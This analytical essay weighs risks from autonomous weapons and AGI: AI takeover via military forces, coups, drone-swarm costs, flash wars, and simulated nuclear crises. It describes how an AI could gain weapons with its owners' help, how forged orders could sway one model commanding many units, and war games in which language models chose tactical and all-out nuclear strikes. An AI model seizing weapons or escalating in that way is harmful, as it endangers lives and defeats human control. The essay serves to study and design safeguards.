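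Their argument about selection is better because it depends more on the owners' motives than on the AI's. An AI that rebels early has to escape and improve itself at the same time, and these tasks conflict. Escaping favours a small, agile program that monitors the outside world, while self-improvement takes time and tends to produce a larger program. Rebelling also turns the AI's owners against it. An AI whose owners help it avoids these difficulties, and they can restart it if it crashes. The AIs that advance fastest may therefore be those that work with their owners to gain power, and owners who want this are likely to be military or to think like soldiers.

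If this is right, the first AI capable of a takeover would not have to steal weapons, because its owners would already have given it some. Turchin and Denkenberger report the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's objection that an AI is unlikely to build its own military infrastructure because everyone would see it. He expects it to seize nuclear weapons instead, or to make something small, perhaps a biological weapon. This is a strong objection if the AI has to hide, but it doesn't apply to an AI that arms itself with a government's approval.

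The evidence for the selection argument is mixed. The leading AI systems of 2026 come from companies, not armies. However, Turchin and Denkenberger point out that armies have often let others do the early research and then spent heavily to speed it up, as they did with nuclear physics, rockets and computers in the 1940s. Military contracts with AI companies could have a similar result even if armies never run the laboratories themselves.

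A failed takeover could also be dangerous. If the AI crashed during a war, because of a bug or an attempt to rewrite itself, its autonomous weapons might keep fighting with nobody in command.

### Whether the weapons would question their orders

In response to the fear that a hostile AI would seize the weapons, Bogosian argued that armies protect their equipment well and that a machine fit to replace a soldier would question unlawful orders.

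Events since 2017 have weakened the first answer but not refuted it. GPT-6 Astra broke through the AI Security Institute's hardened test network, though that network was not military and had no human defenders. Real weapons can also be much less secure than Bogosian assumed. After a Russian drone killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, in July 2026, investigators could read its navigation images and targeting code because its computer was unencrypted, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*.

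The drones in that attack, however, carried no antennas for contacting an operator, so nobody could have taken one over by radio in flight. Bogosian rightly observed in 2019 that remotely controlled robots are probably easier to hack than autonomous ones. Autonomous drones are vulnerable before launch, when someone loads their software. An intruder who corrupted an update at the factory or the depot might gain control of every machine that received it, and no one could call those machines back after launch.

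The second answer does not cover simple weapons, which cannot reason about their orders. When a commenter raised this problem, Bogosian replied that it might be easier to provide ethical guidance for narrow machines. This has some merit, since a drone that recognises only armoured vehicles is of little use against a crowd. But somebody could remove that protection by loading a new list of targets.

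Now suppose the weapons do have general intelligence and the same model runs all of them. A forger needs 500 of an army's 1,000 units to obey a fake order. If each unit has a human commander with an independent 10% chance of believing the order, about 100 will obey, and the forger has practically no chance of reaching 500. If copies of one model command all the units, and the model has a 10% chance of believing the order, there is a 10% chance that all 1,000 units obey, and otherwise none do. The average number of units that obey is still 100, but the forger's chance of success has risen from almost zero to 10%.

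A forger who had stolen a copy of the model could also try thousands of orders on it in private and send only one that worked, which would be impossible with a human colonel.

Using copies of one model can also make an army more trustworthy. If the model refuses unlawful orders very reliably, all 1,000 units will refuse, and the leader cannot look for the few commanders willing to obey. Bogosian's suspicious machines could then be a better safeguard than human soldiers have ever been. That depends almost entirely on how well the developers trained the model and who can retrain it.

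### What armies had fielded by late 2026

Armies are still a long way from not needing soldiers. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists 26 military systems with AI or unmanned capabilities, using public information from 2019 to 2024. It classifies 14 as deployed, including Russia's Lancet, a drone that crashes into its target and reportedly has some ability to find it by itself. The list also includes software that only advises commanders, so a deployed system doesn't necessarily pick its own targets. Some weapons can switch between waiting for human authorisation and acting without it, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how autonomous they are.

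The war in Ukraine provides the best evidence of what armies use. For about two years, both sides have flown drones that steer themselves for the last seconds of an attack, which soldiers call last-mile autonomy. An operator finds and marks a target, and the software stays locked on even if jamming cuts the radio link. Hindustan Times reports that Ukraine's defence ministry counted ten times as many successful strikes with AI guidance in September 2026 as at the start of the year. In tests that month, a drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. The ministry says that a human decides whether to use the technology.

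In the Zaporizhzhia attack on 6 July, Russian operators launched about six drones towards a petrol station 14 km behind the front line. Software on one drone chose its target, most likely the propane tanks that it had been trained to recognise. The drone missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. Its computer was an Nvidia model that costs from $249 and is sold to students. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, called it the first documented case in which a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting had killed civilians.

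It is not fully clear how much of the targeting the drone did itself. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) says that operators directed it towards the petrol station and that its software appeared to use visual recognition to pick the specific target. Both accounts rely on a New York Times investigation, which drew on the wreckage and on Ukrainian officials and experts. If the operators had a particular petrol station in mind, the software selected only which part of it to attack. No person made that choice, but it is a small one compared with searching a city for a target.

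In most combat systems in this war, the algorithm does the calculation and detection but a commander or operator still makes the final decision to fire, a Ukrainian association of arms makers told RBC-Ukraine's *Рік до війни без людей?*. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, has warned that AI as well as people may be making battlefield decisions as early as next year. Dmytro Sofyna, who heads a Ukrainian AI research company, expects reaction times to fall severalfold as algorithms take over some of the stages between detecting a target and acting. Each of those stages now involves a person who could object.

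The United States is reorganising its forces around autonomous weapons. Financial Express' *Is AI taking over modern warfare?* reports that defence secretary Pete Hegseth has announced a command for autonomous warfare under an officer of four-star rank, the highest in normal use. RBC-Ukraine reports that the country is also reviewing its rules on autonomous weapons. Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, even as the Pentagon adds AI to its weapons.

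A plotter could not use these drones instead of soldiers. People build them, drive them to the front, charge them and launch them. A drone that destroys itself on impact can kill a minister, but it cannot arrest one, occupy a television station or guard parliament. A leader with 10,000 such drones could terrify a capital city but would still need many people to govern it.

In 2017 Bogosian expected automation to be slow, pointing out that in the seventy years after the Second World War, tank crews had shrunk only from six to four and destroyer crews from 350 to 250. AI-guided strikes, by contrast, rose tenfold within nine months. The two measures are not quite comparable, because a strike guided by software may need as many people behind it as one guided by hand. But Bogosian's examples were machines designed around a crew, and small drones never had one on board. The number of people an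 army needs per thousand drones would be a better guide to the risk of a coup than the number of drones, but none of these accounts includes that figure.

### Safeguards

Bogosian suggested in 2019 that autonomous weapons should never target their own country's people. The rule is simple, and a leader who wanted to use the weapons at home would first have to get someone to change the software, which would take time and involve more people. The rule would be hard to apply in a civil war, or on a border where a machine cannot tell citizens from foreigners. It also doesn't protect anyone else, so a government could use its weapons to seize power in a neighbouring country.

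A broader rule would have the weapons refuse every unlawful order. Someone then has to decide what the law says, and leaders who seize power often claim to be defending the constitution. In Bolivia, reasonable people disagreed about who the lawful president was. The rule also conflicts with the need to control misaligned AI, because it gives a machine grounds to disobey any order it judges illegal. The conflict is much smaller if refusal can only mean not firing, because a weapon that stays on the ground is far less dangerous than one that may act against the person who gave the order.

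Neither rule helps if the developer has built a secret loyalty into the AI. Forethought's paper therefore recommends that AI projects audit their systems for hidden loyalties, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. In the example of the forged order, suppose five unrelated models each run 200 units and each has a 10% chance of being fooled. The forger needs to fool at least three of them, which happens less than 1% of the time, compared with 10% for a single model. The improvement depends on the models being different, because the same trick might work on all five if they learned from similar data by similar methods.

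Command can be divided as well. Amodei mainly fears that too few "fingers on the button" could let a handful of people operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He suggests more direct and immediate oversight, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive. He regards domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda as entirely illegitimate, but he doesn't rule out fully autonomous weapons, because democracies may need them for defence. A commenter on Bogosian's first post went further and imagined giving every citizen a cryptographic key, so that the public could vote on whom the weapons obeyed. The commenter recognised that a majority could then turn the weapons on a minority, unless the weapons also had built-in limits to protect people's rights.

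Dividing command slows decisions. A parliamentary committee cannot approve each shot at an incoming missile. It could more easily control orders to deploy the weapons inside the country, where a delay of a few hours would seldom be a disaster. Plotters might try to evade this check by inventing a foreign attack.

The most familiar safeguard is to require human approval for every strike. Its value against a coup depends on how many people give the approval. An illegal order to 10,000 drones has to get past 10,000 people if each drone needs its own operator. If one officer can approve all the strikes by pressing a key, the rule guards against some machine errors but offers little protection against that officer. General NS Raja Subramani, India's chief of defence staff, insists that "the decision has to be made by the commander", according to Financial Express. That would reassure someone worried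 about a runaway machine, but not someone worried that the commander will misuse the weapons.

All these safeguards are easier to introduce while armies consist mostly of people. A court that ordered changes to the weapons' software today could expect human soldiers and police to enforce its ruling. If a leader already commanded enough obedient machines to hold off those soldiers and police, the court could not enforce it.

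## Autonomous weapons as a means of mass killing and a cause of war

A country whose armed forces always obeyed the courts could still lose thousands of people to a swarm of small drones, or get into a war because its autonomous weapons fired first. Neither danger requires a misaligned AI or a coup. Most of the calculations on the subject are in an exchange between Aguirre and Bogosian in the comments under Aguirre's post.

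### The price of a swarm

In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, Aguirre calls something a weapon of mass destruction if one person can use it to kill many others with very little support. Guns and tanks don't qualify, because killing more people with them takes more soldiers. He thinks small autonomous drones would qualify if each carried an explosive charge and found its own victim. The Future of Life Institute portrayed such drones in the 2017 short film *Slaughterbots*.

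Aguirre thinks mass production could bring the price down to $100 a drone. He assumes that half the drones would kill someone and that delivery would double the cost:

cost per death = $100 × 2 ÷ 0.5 = $400

An attack that killed 100,000 people would therefore take 200,000 drones and cost $40 million. By comparison, he estimates that a 100-kiloton nuclear bomb would kill about 200,000 people in San Francisco.

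A swarm of autonomous weapons may not be cheaper than a nuclear bomb for a country that already makes nuclear bombs. In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) collected estimates of $4.9 million for an American B61 nuclear bomb and $18 million to $53 million for a North Korean warhead. They conclude that swarms might be somewhat less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction. But a nuclear programme costs billions before it produces its first warhead, and it needs fissile material, which other states watch closely. Swarms would therefore appeal mostly to governments that cannot get nuclear weapons.

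Aguirre also thinks people would be more willing to use autonomous weapons. A swarm leaves buildings and farmland intact for whoever wants to seize them. It could pick out people by uniform, language, ethnic group or face, which might ease the conscience of someone who would hesitate to destroy a whole city.

### Range, shelter and factories

Bogosian replied that a $100 drone can fly only about 100 metres. Consumer drones with a range of 1 to 8 kilometres cost hundreds or thousands of dollars, and a killer drone would also have to carry explosives and a computer. At a guessed speed of 20 km/h, which allows for obstacles, a drone would need half an hour to fly 10 kilometres from its container. The first explosions would warn everyone else. Most people are indoors or in vehicles at any given time, and would only have to stay there until the batteries ran out, probably within minutes. An attacker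 could use several containers, but would then have to coordinate them.

The range problem is worse if the drones fit in one 40-foot shipping container, as Aguirre claims they plausibly could. Such a container holds about 67 cubic metres, so each of 200,000 drones would get roughly a third of a litre, the volume of a drinks can, which leaves little room for a large battery.

Bogosian also doubted that terrorists could make hundreds of thousands of killing machines, or that an army would build them and then lose them. Aguirre answered that he was more worried about smaller states, which could make them or buy them from exporters such as Turkey and China. He thought Bogosian was assuming that attackers would improve their weapons very little while defenders protected every street and square. Even if the defences worked, he argued, they would be expensive and people would live in fear. Bogosian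 replied that anyone who imagines better attacks should also imagine better defences.

### Drone warfare since 2022

The war in Ukraine has provided evidence that neither man had in 2020. Ukraine made well over a million small drones in 2024. Many cost a few hundred dollars, carry explosives and can fly more than ten kilometres. So Bogosian was too pessimistic about how far cheap drones could fly, and the industrial barrier is much lower for a state than he suggested, although it still seems high for a terrorist group.

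Attackers can also coordinate several launch sites. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service used 117 drones, smuggled deep into Russia in lorries, to attack several air bases on the same day. But the operation took about a year and a half to prepare. A swarm of 200,000 would be well over a thousand times larger, and even a state's secret service would have trouble hiding it.

The war in Ukraine mostly supports Bogosian on shelter. Ukrainians in cities near the front have hung nets over roads and learned to stay indoors, and both armies jam radio links. Small drones have killed many soldiers and a considerable number of civilians, but nobody has used them to kill tens of thousands of people in a day. Aguirre's estimate is very sensitive to the share of drones that kill someone. If a drone costs $500 and only one in twenty kills someone, each death costs $10,000. Killing 100,000 people would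 then take two million drones and $1 billion, which some governments could afford but hardly any terrorist group could.

Neither side in the war has yet used the kind of swarm Aguirre has in mind. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that both sides were using tens of thousands of drones but that people controlled most of them remotely. The drones didn't really cooperate with one another either. Sending 200,000 piloted drones at once takes 200,000 pilots, so piloted drones do not meet Aguirre's definition of a weapon of mass destruction. Good autonomous targeting would remove that limit. It is already fairly cheap, though the computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone alone costs more than twice what Aguirre allowed for the whole weapon.

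### From a city to a global catastrophe

An attack that killed a hundred thousand people would be one of the worst in history, but it would fall below Maas and colleagues' threshold for a global catastrophe. They set that threshold at one million deaths across several regions of the world, within a period of minutes to several years. Killing a million people would take two million drones and $400 million on Aguirre's figures, or 20 million drones and $20 billion on the less favourable figures above.

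Maas and colleagues doubted that anyone could obtain enough drones within a decade or so, citing a 2019 forecast that militaries worldwide would buy only 2,000 attack drones in the following ten years. Ukraine has since made more than 2,000 small drones in an average day, so this part of their argument is now weaker, although the forecast was probably about larger aircraft. Their other reasons have held up better. Attackers would have to deliver the swarms to several parts of the world, and terrorists would have to prepare in secret on an enormous scale. States that want to threaten whole cities often have nuclear weapons already.

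They also report Turchin's view that swarms could become a catastrophic risk only if more advanced technologies such as AGI were delayed, drones became extremely cheap (perhaps less than $1 each), defences lagged behind, and armies adopted swarms as a strategic weapon. The first condition weakens the case for worrying about swarms during an AGI transition. If AGI arrives soon, it may bring other dangers before drones become this cheap, though it might also make them cheaper.

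Maas and colleagues think more research is needed on the use of drones to deliver chemical or biological agents and on their use by governments for genocide. In the first case, the number of deaths would depend mostly on the agent. Bogosian's objections are much weaker in the second, because range is not a problem for a government that controls the territory, and its victims cannot stay indoors for a year. In Rwanda in 1994, at least half a million people were murdered in about a hundred days, largely with machetes, clubs and guns. Killing on that scale does not require drones, but the organisers needed a great many people to take part, and a government with enough drones might not.

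### Flash war

Aguirre worries most about accidental war. Scharre calls the extreme case a "flash war", by analogy with the flash crash of 6 May 2010. Automated trading helped drive American share prices down about 9% that day, before they recovered most of the loss within the hour. Trading algorithms respond to one another in milliseconds, so nobody can step in between trades.

Armies could get into the same position without wanting to. If one side's weapons respond in two seconds and the other side waits for an officer, the slower side may lose its weapons before the officer has decided. This gives it a strong reason to automate too, even if its commanders distrust the machines. Suppose two fleets of armed drones meet, each takes two seconds to respond to the other, and a commander needs five minutes to understand what is happening. The fleets could exchange fire 75 times in that time,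 so a single mistaken shot could become a battle before anyone knew it was a mistake.

Stock exchanges now have circuit breakers, rules that halt trading when prices move too sharply. They work because everyone on an exchange has to follow its rules. Scharre sees no good equivalent in war, where no one has the authority to order a pause. He also points out that an officer given an ambiguous order, such as to defend himself, can follow it without starting a war. He isn't sure that AI would understand the consequences of its actions in the same way.

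Aguirre adds that testing might not solve the problem. A commander wants to know exactly what a weapon will do, but an enemy who knew the same thing could exploit it. Designers would therefore be under pressure to make their weapons hard to predict. When two such systems met, neither side could predict much from its own tests.

Bogosian accepted in 2019 that autonomous weapons would probably make escalation worse, but he thought several things would limit the damage. A government can accept money for a destroyed drone in a way that it cannot for a dead crew, so a clash between machines causes less anger. He expected that most flash battles wouldn't cause wars, just as most flash crashes don't cause recessions. Fast defences would also make a surprise attack less attractive. In his exchange with Aguirre, he asked how the same weapons could be safe enough for their users that governments would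 use them freely, yet so likely to drag those governments into a major war.

A government may underestimate a danger that appears only when two automated forces meet, so there is no real contradiction. But Bogosian makes a good point about the aftermath. A five-minute battle that destroys a hundred drones over empty sea leaves both governments time to talk. The battle is much more dangerous if the drones sink a crewed ship or blind a radar that warns of nuclear attack, or if the governments have also automated the decision about what to do next. Scharre expects warfare beyond human control to take several decades to develop, if it develops at all. The closest experience so far comes from automated air defences. Navies have had them since at least the 1980s but have seldom used the automatic modes in combat, and American Patriot batteries were involved in friendly-fire accidents in 2003.

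### Two ways to count the dead

Autonomous weapons could save many soldiers' lives, which has to count in their favour. Aguirre weighs this against the chance of nuclear war. Suppose that replacing soldiers with machines saves D lives but raises the probability of a nuclear war by Δ, and that such a war would kill N people. On average, the machines cost more lives than they save if

Δ > D/N

If the machines save 50,000 soldiers and a nuclear war would kill one billion people, D/N is 0.00005. An increase of more than 0.005 percentage points, or one chance in 20,000, would be enough to cancel the benefit. (The formula in Aguirre's post was slightly different, and a reader corrected it, but the difference is negligible when N is so much larger than D.)

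Bogosian's calculation in his 2019 post is much more favourable to the weapons. He assumes that full automation saves every soldier and no civilians. If a fraction c of war deaths are civilian, the total rises only if wars become more than 1/c times as frequent. After reviewing recent wars, he took c to be about a half, so wars would have to more than double in frequency. He thought this highly unlikely, since governments would still have their own civilians to lose. His data vary a great deal from war to war:

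| War | Civilian share of deaths, in Bogosian's review | How many times as frequent wars like it could become before total deaths rose |
|---|---|---|
| Iran–Iraq War | 10 to 40% | 2.5 to 10 |
| Bosnian War | 40% | 2.5 |
| Kosovo War | 73 to 84% | 1.2 to 1.4 |

Both calculations are correct, but Bogosian assumes that the additional wars would be like the ones in his data, none of which became nuclear. Aguirre assumes that each additional conflict brings a small chance of a war thousands of times deadlier than the average, and that chance largely determines the result.

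The two can be combined. Suppose that an average war kills 100,000 people, half of them civilians, and has a probability e of leading to a nuclear war that kills one billion. Automation saves the 50,000 soldiers but does nothing for the victims of a nuclear war. The break-even increase in the number of wars is then:

| Chance that a war becomes nuclear (invented) | Expected deaths per war with soldiers | Expected deaths per war without soldiers | Increase in wars that cancels the benefit |
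|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 200,000 | 150,000 | 33% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,100,000 | 1,050,000 | 5% |

Bogosian's comfortable margin almost disappears once one war in a thousand goes nuclear.

Bogosian later tried to estimate the benefit. About 87,000 people a year were dying in conflicts involving states, so cutting this by a quarter would save some 650,000 lives over thirty years. He also suggested replacing Aguirre's wide ranges with averages of about a 10% chance of a major nuclear war and four billion deaths. On these numbers, raising the chance of nuclear war from 10% to a little over 10.016% would cancel the benefit. At the low end of Aguirre's ranges, a 0.5% chance of a war that kills one billion, the chance would have to rise to about 0.565%, a relative increase of 13%. Bogosian conceded that the risk of nuclear escalation was much more important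 than some of the direct effects.

This concession settles which effect to look at, but not whether autonomous weapons make nuclear war more likely. If Bogosian is right that clashes between machines are easier to forgive, Δ could even be negative, and the weapons would then save lives in both ways. Nobody can measure a change of 0.005 percentage points in the probability of something that has never happened. Aguirre's inequality is therefore a strong argument for caution, because a small mistake about Δ could mean so many deaths, but it is not evidence that Δ is positive.

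### A war over AGI itself

A race to build AGI could also start a war between states that have no autonomous weapons. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state has reason to fear a rival's superintelligence whether or not the rival can control it, since a rival in control may be able to dominate everyone else and a loss of control would endanger everyone. The threatened state may therefore sabotage the project, first with spies and cyberattacks and, if these fail, by bombing data centres.

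Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope this threat will prevent war. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. No state would make an open bid for dominance, because it would expect its rivals to wreck the project. They also recommend building data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

The same reasoning can lead to war, though. A government that thinks purely about advantage would attack if

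q × L > W

where q is the chance that the rival is about to gain a permanent lead, L is what the government would lose if that happened, and W is the cost of a war now. If L is five times W, a 20% chance is enough. The government has to guess q, perhaps from satellite pictures and a few intercepted messages. A false report of a breakthrough could therefore start a war even if AGI was still far away, or would never have given anyone a permanent lead.

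The nearest precedents for an attack on a rival's AI project are preventive attacks on nuclear programmes. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 with crewed aircraft, and no larger war followed. Its attack on Iran in June 2025, which it justified largely by Iran's nuclear programme, began twelve days of open war. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but the leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have them. An AI project may also be harder to stop than a reactor, because engineers can copy a model to other computers. An attacker would then have to strike early or hit many sites, and the rival might mistake a broad attack for the start of a larger war.

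These examples suggest that sabotage doesn't always escalate, but they are poor evidence about an attack on a nuclear power. Autonomous weapons seem clearly unnecessary for such an attack, because existing missiles, bombers and malware can reach a data centre, and people would make the decision to use them.

### AI advice in a nuclear crisis

AI could also affect a nuclear crisis through the advice it gives. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But AI may still write the assessments and suggest the options that reach those humans.

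*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) reports that all five language models tested in war games escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three newer models play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises totaling 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to represent an accident.

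| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it at least threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for use on or near a battlefield, while strategic ones threaten an enemy's homeland. At least one side used a tactical weapon in 20 of the 21 war games, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games*. All-out war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times GPT-5.2 chose a slightly less extreme option that the games' accident rule escalated to all-out war.

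GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear attack just before time ran out. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. The most conciliatory move any model made was to return to the starting position.

The results are alarming, but the game encouraged some of this behaviour. Every game had a winner, and a model that was about to lose at a deadline had little left to protect. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) points out that the scenarios were extreme and that Payne did not use the companies' best models. The deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, so Payne could not completely separate the effects of time pressure and story.

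Jensen and colleagues got a much milder result with a different design. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied the wording and the country the model was advising, which produced 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt to eight models five times. In the escalation scenarios, a model had to choose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers and threatened to use them in 8% to 22%.

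Part of the gap between the two studies comes from how they count nuclear use. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with an independent 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would use one in about 28% of such games. Payne found 64% to 86%, so the hostile opponent, the aim of winning and the extreme scenarios probably explain much of the remaining gap. League and Dawson (2026) ran their own game between two nuclear powers with a border dispute, and argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that nobody yet knows the source of the escalation.

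The benchmark's most worrying finding may be that the models' advice was inconsistent. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% of the prompts a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A president who asked only once would not see that the same model might recommend the opposite if asked again. The models also chose nuclear options much more often when advising North Korea (31%) than the United States (10%). The study's results cannot show whether this reflects bias or real differences in strategy.

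Each scenario in the benchmark was a single question, with no chance to ask for more information, consult allies or negotiate privately. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues gave human experts the same tests, so we can't tell whether people would have been more careful. Scale AI, which helped create the benchmark, says in its announcement, *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), that AI should not make nuclear decisions.

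Scharre thinks AI could make nuclear forces safer in some ways. Leaders may have only minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles, and better analysis could give them more time and more reliable information. His main reason for caution is the case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a new satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Petrov thought a real attack would involve far more than five, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm, though he later put the odds that he was right at about 50/50.

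A modern language model might well identify five missiles as an implausible first strike, and it could do so faster than Petrov did. But the inconsistency that Jensen and colleagues found suggests it might not do so every time. A tired officer with ten minutes to decide might find it harder to trust his own doubts if the model gave him a confident assessment. A nuclear war that began this way would need no autonomous weapon, because people would read the advice, give the order and launch the missiles.

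## What limits on autonomous weapons would and would not prevent

A ban on autonomous weapons would not stop a president from launching missiles on bad advice from an AI. Whether restricting these weapons is worth the effort depends on which route to disaster one has in mind. The table is based on a perfectly effective ban, under which no government, company or armed group builds or keeps an autonomous weapon. A misaligned AI might still violate the ban once it controlled its own factories.

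| Route | Effect of a fully effective ban | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover through software, money and people | Harder | The AI would find no ready-made forces to seize, but it could still recruit people or build its own weapons. |
| Cyberattack | Untouched | Malicious code is not a physical weapon, so the ban would not cover it. |
| Disease | Untouched | A pathogen doesn't select its targets, and people can release one without drones. |
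| Gradual loss of control | Untouched, unless people try to reverse it | People hand over the work voluntarily, and force matters only if they later want it back. |
| Coup | Harder | The plotters would need soldiers or police, who might refuse. |
| War | Harder to start by accident | Automated fleets could not set each other off, but states could still fight over AGI with existing missiles. |
| Mass killing by a drone swarm | Blocked | The swarm is itself an autonomous weapon. |

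The ban would be useful mainly for helping to prevent coups and accidental wars, whether or not AI ever becomes misaligned. Someone who thinks most of the danger comes from engineered diseases, or from a superintelligence that appears suddenly, should expect little from it.

Hardly anyone proposes a ban this broad, which would also forbid the automatic defences that protect ships from missiles. A News reports that Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaigners, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, Aguirre would start with small drones that hunt people, because they are easy to abuse and offer major powers little military advantage. He would leave most defensive systems unrestricted and negotiate over everything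 in between.

A partial ban of this kind would cover the swarm and the machines most useful to a dictator facing a crowd. It would do much less to prevent accidental war, because it would still allow fleets that attack ships, vehicles and other drones, and these are the weapons most likely to start one. It would also be harder to enforce, since new software could turn a legal anti-vehicle drone into an illegal anti-personnel one.

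### Human approval and AI in command

People often confuse two other restrictions with a ban. A human-approval rule would let armies keep their armed machines but require a person to authorise each attack. The second restriction would keep general-purpose AI, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, out of weapons command. Armies could still use a drone that recognises tanks, but they could not put a model that can plan and reason in charge of a thousand drones. Neither rule would affect cyberattacks or disease, or do much about a gradual loss of control.

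| Route | Human approval of each attack | No general-purpose AI in weapons command |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover by a misaligned AI | Harder, unless the AI can forge approvals or remove the check | Harder, because nobody hands the AI an army, though it might still break into one |
| Coup | Harder only if many people have to approve | Slightly harder, because simple machines need more people to direct them |
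| Accidental war | Much harder, if approval takes long enough for someone to think | Little effect, because simple systems can also set each other off |
| Drone swarm | Impractical on a large scale, unless one approval covers many strikes | Untouched, because the targeting software can be simple |

The approval rule would still allow the guided drones that are common in Ukraine, as long as the operator picks the target before jamming cuts the radio link. It would forbid drones that choose their own targets after the link is gone. Aguirre thinks remotely piloted microdrones could provide most of the military advantages of autonomous ones except where an enemy blocks the signal. But jamming is constant in Ukraine, so that exception applies to much of the war.

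A person who approved strikes by reflex would catch few mistakes but might still prevent a massacre, because he would probably notice that the targets were demonstrators. One reader of Aguirre's post doubted that approval would achieve anything if a man in an office simply pressed "confirm" every time. Governments have resisted even a weaker requirement. RBC-Ukraine reports that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending a draft in Geneva and removed a requirement that a person check military targets identified by AI before a strike.

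Some companies have adopted the rule about general-purpose AI for their own products. OpenAI published principles in July 2026 that bar the American military from using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The principles also rule out "high-stakes automated decisions", though it isn't clear that this covers advice to a president who makes the final decision.

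Of the three restrictions, keeping general-purpose AI out of command does most to address the fear that people will give a misaligned AI an army because they trust it. Armies would also give up less than under a ban, since they could keep their air defences and guided drones. But this restriction becomes harder to apply as the software in ordinary weapons grows more capable, because someone has to decide when a targeting program has become a general-purpose AI.

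### A rehearsal for governing AGI

Aguirre's first reason for working on autonomous weapons is that he thinks governing them would be practice for governing AGI. In both cases, rivals are tempted to race and neglect safety, governments and companies keep secrets, and people may be unable to predict or control what they have built. As both technologies improve, the danger shifts from their incompetence to their competence.

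The institutions that could manage an AGI race don't exist yet, and Aguirre doubts that they will appear quickly when needed. Bodies such as the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, leave military questions out of their work on AI to make agreement easier. They therefore get no practice with the questions that would matter most in a race between great powers. A treaty on autonomous weapons would force armies to take part, and it would show that states can set at least one limit on what people may delegate to machines.

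He also thought in 2020 that these weapons offered the easiest possible win. Most AI researchers opposed an arms race in them, and few companies were making money from them. In a survey that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had commissioned, about 61% of people opposed their use and 22% supported it. (Aguirre's post at first had these figures the wrong way round, until a reader corrected him.)

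Bogosian questioned nearly every part of this in the comments. A landmine is technically a simple autonomous weapon, since it attacks whoever steps on it, and he asked whether the 1997 Ottawa Treaty banning anti-personnel landmines had taught anyone much about coordinating on AGI. He said that perhaps it had, but he didn't know. He also thought that a complete ban would defeat the purpose of a rehearsal, because the world needs practice in developing AI responsibly, not in prohibiting it.

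Aguirre answered that a complete ban was very unlikely. Armies could still practise on nonlethal machines and defences, he said, and societies could practise delegating serious decisions in other areas, such as the courts. He thought the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was a closer comparison than the landmine treaty, and he believed it had taught people something about governing dangerous technology.

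The history of that convention supports both men. The United States renounced biological weapons on its own in 1969, and the treaty followed within three years, which fits Aguirre's view that condemning a weapon comes before agreeing not to have it. But the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, and the convention had no inspectors to catch it. An AGI treaty without inspectors could leave the countries that obeyed it behind without making anyone safer.

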